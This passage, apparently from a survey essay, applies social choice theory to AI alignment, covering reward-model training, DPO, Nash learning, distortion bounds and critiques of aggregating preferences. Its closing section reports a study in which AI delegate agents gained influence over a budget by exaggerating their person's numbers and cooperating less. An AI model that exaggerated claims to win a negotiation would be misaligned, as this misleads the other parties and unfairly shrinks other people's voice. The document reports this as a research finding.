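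Now suppose that A, B, C and D from the five-person example are a chatbot's possible answers.

| Answer | Win rate without D | Score without D | Win rate with D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.27 | 60% | 0.32 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 67% | 0.54 |
| C | 40% | −0.27 | 40% | −0.32 |
| D | | | 33% | −0.54 |

A gets the highest reward when the candidates are A, B and C, but B does once D is added, so the method fails independence of irrelevant alternatives. With D in the data, the fitted scores predict that B will beat A 55% of the time, although A wins 60% of their comparisons.

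The result also depends on how often D appears. If D comes up less than half as often as each of the other answers, A keeps the highest score. The answers usually come from a language model, so which answers the model tends to produce can affect which one scores highest, just as a committee chair can influence a vote by setting the agenda.

The same applies to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to visitors' choices between two anonymous answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Its ranking therefore depends partly on which models each one is compared with.

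### Keeping only the majority's choice

Many developers collect several people's judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the method into Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many one-to-one majority votes they win. A beats every rival by 3 votes to 2, so it comes first with or without D. (Strictly, A's score would grow without limit because A never loses under these labels. A small penalty on large scores prevents this and leaves the order unchanged.)

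The choice to discard minority labels determines whether the result here is Condorcet's winner or Borda's, though it can look like routine data cleaning. Discarding them also makes a 3-to-2 vote indistinguishable from a unanimous one.

### From scores to answers

The last step of training can turn a small gap in scores into a large gap in behaviour. In the ideal case, the new frequency of an answer is proportional to its old frequency times e^(s × score), where s measures how hard developers push the model towards high scores. Suppose the model originally gave the four answers equally often. With s at 1, it gives B 39% of the time, A 31%, C 17% and D 13%. With s at 10, it gives B 90% of the time and A 10%, and almost never gives C, which two of the five people like best. Researchers call this narrowing preference collapse.

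The original model also affects the result. If it gave A ten times as often as B, A would still be slightly more common than B after training with s at 10. In May's terms, the procedure is not neutral, because it favours whatever the original model tended to say. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that adjusts the language model without training a separate reward model, has the same ideal result, so it also depends on the original model. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) treats DPO as a voting rule that produces a lottery and depends on a reference model.

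These mathematical results describe idealised training. Real reward models are trained on only a small sample of comparisons and use the same parameters to score answers to every question, so they may follow the Borda rule only roughly.

### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and these duplicates can change which answer wins under the Borda rule. Suppose 20 people compare three descriptions of Paris, which focus on romance, art and food. Eleven rank them romance, art, food; six rank them art, food, romance; and three rank them food, romance, art. Romance has the highest average win rate, 62.5%, compared with 57.5% for art. If a second, equally good food description is added, art beats each food description 85% of the time, while romance beats each only 55% of the time. Art then leads romance by 67% to 60%, even though nobody has changed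 their mind about either.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard training has this weakness, and they propose a repair. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-duplicates split a region, so their combined weight is about what one would have alone. In a simple case with three answers, one has a weight of 0.375, and adding a close copy gives the two a combined weight of 0.42. In the Paris example, if the two food descriptions share one description's weight, romance wins again.

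Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on descriptions of Paris written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which also played three types of raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward at first, but art overtook romance when the data included near-duplicates. Under the weighted method, the rewards hardly changed. The researchers designed the test to produce this problem, so it does not show how often duplicates distort the training of commercial models.

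The repair also requires deciding which answers count as similar, and it does not help with every answer that resembles another. All five people rank D just below B, so D could be a clumsier paraphrase of B. Even if B and D share one answer's weight, B still beats A, by 58% to 57%, because everyone always chooses B over D. The theorem assumes that people are nearly indifferent between near-duplicates and so choose each about half the time.

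### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda rule satisfies the Pareto principle, but a reward model may not. Luise Ge and colleagues proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) for linear reward models, which score an answer by multiplying each of its features by a fixed weight and adding the results. Such a model cannot change one answer's score without changing others, so the best overall fit may contradict a preference that everyone shares.

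*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows by example that the failure can occur even with a single rater. To put numbers on the example, suppose answers differ in detail and politeness, and the rater values a point of politeness twice as much as a point of detail.

| Answer | Detail | Politeness | Rater's value | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
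| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers Z to Y, but the reward model scores Y higher. The model's two weights are limited in size because their squares must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve X, which stands out for its detail, and the model fits those two best by giving detail a weight of almost 1 and politeness only 0.06. It then gets the comparison between Y and Z wrong, but this adds little to the training loss because the two are close. With several raters, no explicit limit is needed, because their disagreements limit the weights in much the same way.

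Large groups of raters are rarely unanimous, but Hollender and Kraiczy apply the result to a case where agreement is more likely, training models on a short list of written principles. If each principle counts as a voter, an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could still get the higher reward. They prove that this failure remains possible when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on its parameters. These are worst cases in which the answers' features stay fixed, whereas developers often train the features too.

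One solution is to change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimous preferences if the differences between compared answers are all equally large and spread evenly across every direction. In the example, X would then no longer dominate the fit. But the rewards can still contradict a consistent majority ranking.

Another solution is to impose the conditions directly and accept a more complicated reward. In the example of the three bears' porridge, the majority ranks the temperatures warm, hot, cold, but a linear reward based on temperature can only rise or fall steadily, so it can't put warm first. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, allow each answer a separate correction to its score. If cold, warm and hot score 0, 1 and 2, adding 1.001 to warm's score produces the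 majority's ranking. They calculate the smallest total correction that makes the rewards follow every unanimous preference and as much of the majority's ranking as the method can keep when there are cycles.

The corrections apply only to answers in the data, so they cannot help a model score new answers. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also choose the linear part to make as few mistakes as possible without the corrections. On real data with separate labels from each rater, this linear part violated unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model. This empirical result concerns reward models, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them.

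### How much welfare comparisons can hide

A single choice between two answers does not record how much the person cares, but how often people choose the answer they like less gives some evidence of it. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that each person chooses X over Y with probability 1/(1 + e^−β(u(X) − u(Y))). The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the answer they prefer. When a person cares little which answer they get, u(X) and u(Y) are close and the choice is nearly random.

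We can apply this to the five people by dividing their ratings by ten and setting β to 4. The three who slightly prefer A then choose it 77% of the time, and the two who strongly prefer B choose it 94% of the time. B therefore wins 52% of the comparisons, even though a majority prefers A. If everyone always chose the option they prefer, A would win 60%, so inconsistency here helps B, which has the larger sum of ratings.

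Even noisy choices, however, can fail to show which answer has the highest average utility. Suppose β is 5 and there are many possible answers. A fifth of the raters give one special answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The rest give the special answer 0 and all the others 0.1. The special answer then has an average utility of 0.2, and each of the others has 0.08. The first group chooses the special answer 99% of the time and the second group 38% of the time, so the special answer wins about half of its comparisons overall. Comparisons between any two other answers also split evenly, because every rater values them equally. The data would look almost the same whichever answer was special, so a training method could pick it out only by chance.

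Gölz and colleagues measure such losses by distortion, here the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to what a method delivers. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This limit is about 2.5 when β is 5 and 5 when β is 10. Even if people make more comparisons, it still applies to any method that gives little or no probability to an answer that loses to every other answer. For RLHF without a penalty for drift, the guarantee is always worse than this limit but no worse than its square, which is 6.4 when β is 5.

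The penalty can make RLHF much worse. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular answer that the original model almost never gives. The fitted scores will reflect how other answers do against the popular one, so they can misrank two answers that people rarely compare with each other. The penalty then keeps the language model from switching to the popular answer, which leaves only the two answers whose scores are least reliable. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion can grow exponentially with β in such cases, and that it can be unlimited, whatever the value of β, if developers can choose which pairs people compare.

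Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons from each person instead of one can be enough to work out how preferences are distributed in the population. Developers could then aim to maximize the sum or product of people's welfare, or any other measure of welfare. How long people take to choose may also indicate how much they care.

### Lotteries that no answer can beat

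Scores are also limited because they always produce a transitive ranking. When Ann, Bob and Cem compare a park, a library and a road, the park beats the library, the library beats the road, and the road beats the park, each by two votes to one. To match these results, the Bradley–Terry formula would need each winner to score 0.69 more than the loser, which is impossible in a cycle. The best fit gives all three projects the same score.

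A more detailed reward model does not solve this. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that when a model can distinguish more answers, it loses less information, but there may also be more preference cycles that no set of scores can fit. In experiments on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, a medium level of detail often gave the best overall fit.

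A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the answers without scoring them. It sets the probabilities so that people prefer its draw to any single answer, or to a draw from any other lottery, at least half the time on average. It gives each of the three projects a probability of one third. A maximal lottery always exists, and if there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery picks it every time.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies this idea to language models. It treats training as a game between two models, which a model wins if people prefer its answer. Developers train the model against versions of itself, aiming for one that does at least as well as any opponent. For a single question and with no penalty for drift, the solution is a maximal lottery.

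Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF achieves the lowest possible distortion. When β is 5, a person's probability of choosing X over Y, minus one half, is at most 1.25u(X) − 0.49u(Y). We can average this bound over everyone, with X drawn from the Nash model and Y from the model with the highest average utility. The Nash model wins at least half the time against any opponent, so 1.25 times its average utility must be at least 0.49 times the best model's. The best model's average utility is therefore at most about 2.5 times the Nash model's. The guarantee also holds with a penalty for drift, provided that we compare the Nash model only with models that stay as close to the original. RLHF lacks this guarantee because the Borda winner does well against opponents on average, but not necessarily against the best one.

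NLHF has a good worst case, but it can still give some people a poor result. If the five people always choose the answer they prefer, the maximal lottery picks A with or without D, so two people always get an answer they rate at 0. When D is in the data, RLHF picks B, which has a larger sum of ratings than A. NLHF rewards winning majority comparisons and randomises only when majorities cycle or tie, so it does not give minorities a proportional share of the answers.

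Drawing several answers and letting people choose would not help those two either, because every draw would be A. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that drawing more answers from a Nash model does not achieve the paper's standard of universal alignment, and proposes a different game that does. Maximal lotteries are also unaffected by exact duplicates, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates can still change them.

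### Choosing the rule deliberately

Developers could also keep reward models and change the loss function, the formula that measures how badly the scores fit people's choices. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes two alternatives. One is meant to follow Copeland's rule by giving little extra credit for a larger gap in scores once the preferred answer is clearly ahead. The other is meant to follow the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of people's pairwise choices. In the five-person example, both rules rank the options A, B, D, C.

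In simulations with five to nine options, the new loss functions usually matched their intended rules better than Bradley–Terry training did, although the Copeland version was unreliable when votes were nearly tied. These simulations did not involve training a language model. An and colleagues prove that the Copeland version favours the majority's choice in any single pair, but they do not prove that its combined scores rank answers by the number of majority votes they win, as Copeland's rule does. If its settings make every correct ordering count the same, it penalises each contradicted choice equally, as the Kemeny rule does.

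### Training on disagreement

Ali and colleagues used toxicity ratings to fine-tune seven language models, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, with DPO. They compared five ways of handling disagreement among raters, using GPT-4o-mini to score how toxic the models' new answers were.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
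| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using the majority's rating. Part of the difference may come from having more data, since each answer had about three ratings. But averaging, which leaves one rating per answer just as majority voting does, did almost as well as keeping them all. This suggests that minority ratings contain useful information that majority voting discards. Requiring full agreement probably did poorly because raters agreed completely on only about 15% of the answers.

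Information about intensity also helped: training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 22% more than training on the same ratings converted to "agree" or "disagree". In both comparisons, the richer data made the models less toxic on average. The toxicity scores did not measure whether the models satisfied the people whose ratings a majority label would have discarded.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines classifiers that sort social media posts into categories such as hateful and offensive. Training on the full spread of raters' labels, instead of the majority's label, did not significantly improve results on posts that raters disagreed about. A classifier that modelled each rater separately did worst on those posts, though it was less confident when it made mistakes on borderline cases. All the classifiers matched the majority's label on roughly 70% of disputed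 posts, so keeping minority labels in the data did not by itself give those labels much more influence.

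## Should preferences be aggregated at all?

Every rule in the earlier sections, from majority voting to the training of reward models, is based on the idea that a decision should depend on what people want. Critics argue that some preferences do not deserve to count, and that there is no neutral way to combine the rest. They have proposed replacing aggregation with agreed principles, bargaining, separate arrangements or discussion. These alternatives avoid some of the problems of voting and adding up preferences, but they usually still need a vote, a weighting or a unanimity test at a later stage.

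### Preferences that may not deserve to count

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) gives several reasons not to simply do what people's choices suggest they want. Ignorance or addiction can lead people to want what harms them. Many people also want to control how others live, and some want to see others fail. Deprived people may have learned to want very little, as described at the end of the discussion of Pareto optimality.

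Suppose ten people live in a village, and one of them practises a religion that the other nine dislike. Practising it is worth 8 points to her, and each of the others loses 1 point from knowing that she does. A majority favours a ban, and adding up the points also supports one, by 9 to 8. A ban is also Pareto optimal, because lifting it would make nine people worse off. Counting every preference therefore assumes that her neighbours' disapproval matters in the same way as her loss, which is a moral position.

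One reply is to leave some preferences out, as Harsanyi did with those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Excluding every preference about other people's lives would also protect the villager, but it would exclude too much. A parent's concern for a child is such a preference, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. To keep the parent's concern and drop the neighbours' disapproval, we need a view about which concerns are legitimate. We cannot get that view by counting preferences, since nine of the ten villagers would vote to count their own disapproval.

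We could instead count what people would want if they were well informed and reasoned well. This would help the two duellists, but perhaps not the villager, whose neighbours might know all about her religion and still want to ban it. Gabriel notes, following David Hume, that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any aim, including hurting oneself or others. Some philosophers hold that reason rules out worthless aims, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass, but they do not agree on which aims are worthless.

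People agree more about basic interests, such as health, security and education. If we counted only those, the neighbours' disapproval would not count. But one person's health can still conflict with another's education, so we would need a rule to decide between them, such as maximising the sum or giving priority to the worst off.

Even when preferences are sensible, adding them up may answer the wrong question. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. The total shows how much users would enjoy the model, not whether it would be fair to the writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat preferences as evidence about what matters, and suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. But a veto is itself a very unequal way of aggregating preferences. These objections are good reasons not to count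 every preference as it stands, but we still have to combine the ones that remain.

### Choices that come before any vote

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that before any procedure can start, somebody has to decide whose views count (standing), how to measure those views, and how to combine them. A procedure can revisit these choices later, but the original choices determine how it does so. For example, in the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

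Standing is hard to settle even for people alive today. About a quarter of them are under 15, so whether children count matters a lot. Excluding dangerous people requires a definition of who is dangerous, and ideas about madness have changed greatly over time. Standing can also be easy to overlook. If a self-driving car learns how fast to go from its passengers, the preferences of everyone else who has to live with the pollution are left out. Baum cites a finding that how a car is programmed can change its energy efficiency by 13%.

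People sometimes defend aggregation by saying that crowds are wise. Baum replies that this defense requires a standard for what counts as a better result. Using the crowd's own opinion as the standard makes the argument circular, and using any other standard means we already have an ethical view that did not come from the crowd.

A rule that follows the views of whoever is in the group also gives people a reason to change the group's membership. If the two people who prefer C drove out two of the three who prefer A, majority voting would pick C. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) gives the example of Indigenous peoples, whose values are underrepresented today because of genocide. Education also changes a society's values, and most people welcome it. We need a standard to distinguish acceptable ways of changing a society's values from unacceptable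 ones, and we cannot derive it from the values that result.

Baum's argument is correct, but it is not a reason to give up aggregation, because anyone who builds a fixed moral theory into a machine must also decide whether animals and future people count, as Baum accepts. The starting choices also don't have to be arbitrary. If several different starting groups would all vote to admit the same people, it matters less which group we start with. However, this does not help those whom every group would leave out, or people who do not exist yet.

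A person deciding alone still has to aggregate competing considerations. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik consider a moderator who must decide whether to censor a famous photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War. The moderator has to weigh its historical importance against the girl's dignity and the distress it may cause. Following the majority of considerations can produce a cycle, just as majority voting can. Suppose that ranking the park, the library and the road by cost, safety and beauty gives the same three orderings as Ann's, Bob's and Cem's. A planner who always prefers the option that ranks higher on two of the three considerations will then get the same cycle as the council.

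### Principles and norms

Gabriel thinks we should look for principles that people with different moral views can each accept for their own reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Human rights are the leading candidate. Some people support them because they believe life is sacred, some see them as part of a contract between citizen and state, and others think these rights have been effective at preventing harm.

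Such principles have less support the more decisions they would settle. Rights against violence are popular almost everywhere but leave most decisions open. Rights to goods such as housing and health care would settle more, but fewer people accept them. Vague wording can also hide disagreement. Gabriel describes a review of 84 codes of AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, one of which was justice and fairness. But people who endorse fairness may disagree about whether it applies only to procedures or also to who gains and who loses.

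An overlapping consensus is a unanimity test like the Pareto principle, but people apply it to principles instead of options. It also requires deciding whose agreement counts. Gabriel would include everyone who is willing to cooperate, so someone has to judge who is willing.

Gabriel's second proposal is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their social position or moral beliefs. They would probably want AI systems to be safe, and might insist that the technology benefit the worst off most. Nobody behind the veil can bargain for a personal advantage, so no vote is needed. But Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about how people there should choose, so we would still have to decide between a sum and maximin.

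A third possibility is to vote on the principles. Gabriel values this because people who have endorsed a principle have more reason to accept it as binding. But they would first have to settle how to vote and whether to represent individuals or states, and Gabriel acknowledges that this raises "the prospect of regress".

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues narrow the task by asking for norms that suit a particular role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming other people. This is an advantage because people who disagree about religion or politics can often agree on what makes a good driver without having to rank every possible state of the world.

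Role-specific norms also describe some AI training better than preferences do. A rater who marks an answer as harmless is judging whether it meets a standard, not expressing a wish. But raters disagree, so developers still have to combine their judgments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention one option, giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly, which resembles maximin.

People must also agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider two tests of whether an agreement is fair. The first is whether anyone could reasonably reject it, which requires a standard of reasonableness. The second is whether everyone gains compared with a fair starting position, which makes the agreement a kind of bargain.

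### How a fallback becomes a share

Suppose Ann and Bob can share 100 dollars if they agree on how to divide it, and each cares only about their own money. Nash's bargaining rule maximises the product of their gains from agreeing, so each gets what they would have had without an agreement plus half of the total gain.

| What happens if they fail to agree | Ann's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|
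| Neither gets anything | 50 | 50 |
| Ann gets 40 and Bob gets nothing | 70 | 30 |
| Ann gets 40 and Bob loses 20 | 80 | 20 |

Bob wants the same thing in all three cases, but his share falls because Ann can manage better without him, and it falls again if she can make him suffer for refusing. This may predict well what they will agree to, and Ann would reject any deal that gave her less than 40. But it is a poor test of fairness unless the fallback is fair, a difficulty that compensating slaveholders also raised.

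A fair fallback does not settle the result either. Suppose Ann and Bob can divide 10 points of utility, Bob can get at most 5, and neither gets anything without an agreement. Nash's rule gives them 5 each. Another rule, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each person the same fraction of the most they could get, so Ann gets 6.67 and Bob gets 3.33. Bargainers who want a fair division still have to choose a rule for combining their interests.

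The outcome of bargaining can also depend on who does it. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports that players presented as AI earned less than players presented as human, even when the AI players were described as delegates for people. The gap was larger when most of the group appeared to be human, and it changed little over ten rounds. People who send an AI system to bargain for them may therefore get less for reasons unrelated to their preferences or their fallback.

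### Acting only where people agree

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, accept that society's ranking will be incomplete. They call an AI system socially aligned if its choices never contradict the rankings on which society generally agrees. The five people in our running example agree only that B is better than D. A system that picks A, B or C would therefore count as socially aligned, and whoever operates it would decide among those three.

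Korinek and Balwit think this is sometimes acceptable. Society may agree that people should be free to choose, as when companies compete for customers and one gains at another's expense. In other cases, any choice will be contentious, and they leave it to political institutions to establish a social preference. They also expect larger groups to agree on less, so this approach gives less guidance when a decision affects more people.

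One proposal is to lower the standard from universal to near-universal agreement. This settles more questions but brings back some of the problems of voting. Suppose 90% is enough. If 90% of people rank X above Y and 90% rank Y above Z, we can be sure only that at least 80% rank X above Z. Society would rank X above Y and Y above Z, but might have no ranking of X and Z.

Even a 90% threshold can produce a cycle when there are ten options. Suppose ten people rank the options in the same circular order, each starting from a different one. Nine of the ten then prefer each option to the next, and the last option to the first. A 90% threshold also lets nine people overrule the tenth, who may be the one the decision harms. Korinek and Balwit give opposition to discrimination as an example of near-universal agreement. But where nearly everyone despises a small minority, mistreating that minority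 would meet the same threshold.

### Going separate ways

People who can each have what they want do not need a joint decision. If A and C were meals instead of policies, three people could have A and two could have C, and all five would get 10 points. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend separate choices for AI systems that have little effect on outsiders. People who cannot agree on a shared system can each use one that follows their own goals and lose only what they might have gained by cooperating.

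Satisfying each person's preferences separately does not work when everyone has to live with the combined result. Suppose 100 people each own a self-driving car, which they can set to drive fast or slowly. Driving fast gives the owner 1 point but takes 0.02 points from each of the other 99 people through pollution and danger. Every owner does better by choosing fast, whatever the others do. But when all of them choose it, each gains 1 point and loses 1.98, so they are all worse off than if everyone had driven slowly, even though every car does exactly what its owner wants.

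The owners would all vote for a common speed limit in this case. If some were in more of a hurry than others, they would disagree about how strict the limit should be and need a rule for setting it. The same is true of a social network whose recommendations please every user but make politics more polarised. The polarisation also affects people who never use the network.

Somebody also has to decide which effects on other people count. The nine villagers could say that their neighbour's religion affects them, because they each lose a point. If disapproval counts as an effect, hardly anything is private, but if we exclude it, we are again judging which preferences are legitimate. Even when people agree on what is private, they may all prefer an outcome that their separate choices would not produce, as Prude and Lewd did.

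### Whether discussion reduces the conflict

Discussion might change what people want, leaving fewer conflicting preferences to combine. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested a more modest hypothesis, that discussion brings preferences closer to being single-peaked. People discussing electricity, for instance, might realise that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is in between. They could then agree on how to order the options from cheapest to cleanest while still disagreeing about which is best.

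The data came from nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Participants ranked the options on 13 issues before and after deliberating. For each issue, List and colleagues calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same line.

That share rose by about 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 14 points for seven issues that had received little public attention, such as how Texas should meet its electricity needs, and fell by less than 1 point for three well-known issues, including the future of the British monarchy. The increase was also larger among participants who knew more facts at the end (15 points) than among those who knew fewer (5 points), which suggests that people were learning and not merely copying political leaders.

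Agreement on first choices rose for only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average, so the participants still needed a vote, but majority voting was less likely to produce a cycle. The weekend's discussion also changed the Condorcet winner for eight of the issues. Whoever writes the briefing materials may therefore have some of the influence that a committee chair has by setting the agenda.

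Six of the nine polls were about electricity in Texas, so the evidence is narrower than the number of issues suggests. An experiment in another poll, in New Haven, supports the idea that discussion caused the increase. Half the participants discussed the local airport first and half tax sharing, and most of the increase came from the discussions themselves.

AI systems can also write a statement for a group to agree on. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of one such system, the Habermas Machine, with 5,734 participants. People gave their opinions on a political question, the system drafted a group statement, and it revised the draft after they criticised it. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred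 the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Discussions with the system reduced disagreement within groups, while unmediated discussions did not.

This process itself uses an aggregation rule. Tessler and colleagues designed the system "with the goal of maximizing group approval ratings". It predicts how each participant would rank several drafts, then combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. If the drafts were A, B, C and D and the system predicted our five people's rankings correctly, it would choose A.

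Tessler and colleagues report that the statements "prominently incorporated dissenting voices" rather than just following the majority. But according to the Harvard summary, they were better than human mediators' statements at presenting the majority's position and no better at including the minority's. The system may therefore make agreement quicker without giving minorities more influence than a human mediator would.

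### Sending an AI representative

Most people have no time to discuss every decision that affects them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could take part for them. An agent interviews a person, then argues on that person's behalf in a discussion with other agents. After each round, another AI system drafts a policy.

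Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 trial discussions in which simulated people had to write rules for governing large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because the participants already agreed. Conflicts appeared when they were given the harder task of dividing a fixed budget among four priorities. This calls for caution about any method that ends in a shared statement, since people can endorse the same words and still want the money spent differently.

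The main experiment used the budget task with 746 Americans. Each joined a discussion with four AI agents, sent an agent to such a discussion, and was interviewed by a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system.

Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure matches a questionnaire that people filled in after each method, but agents recovered only about 58% of the satisfaction gap when people compared all three methods side by side. The remaining difference in perceived fairness between sending an agent and taking part was not statistically significant.

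The other members of these discussions were AI agents playing invented people, so the experiment does not show how participants would feel about losing an argument to their real neighbours. When asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, participants split evenly. They changed their own budgets by 13.9 percentage points after sending an agent, compared with 15.4 after taking part themselves. If discussion is valuable because it leads people to reconsider, sending an agent provides slightly less of that value.

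The process also did not give everyone equal weight. In another 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each person wanted. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group chose 25 percent for each, the score would be 80 out of 100, because a fifth of the money would have to move to match that person's split.

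Agents got results closer to the budget their person wanted when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, though less than stating them honestly. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those based on Mistral Large had the least. One participant in the main experiment wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Nobody chose to weight people's preferences in these ways, and a person represented by a brief, polite agent might never learn that theirs counted for less.
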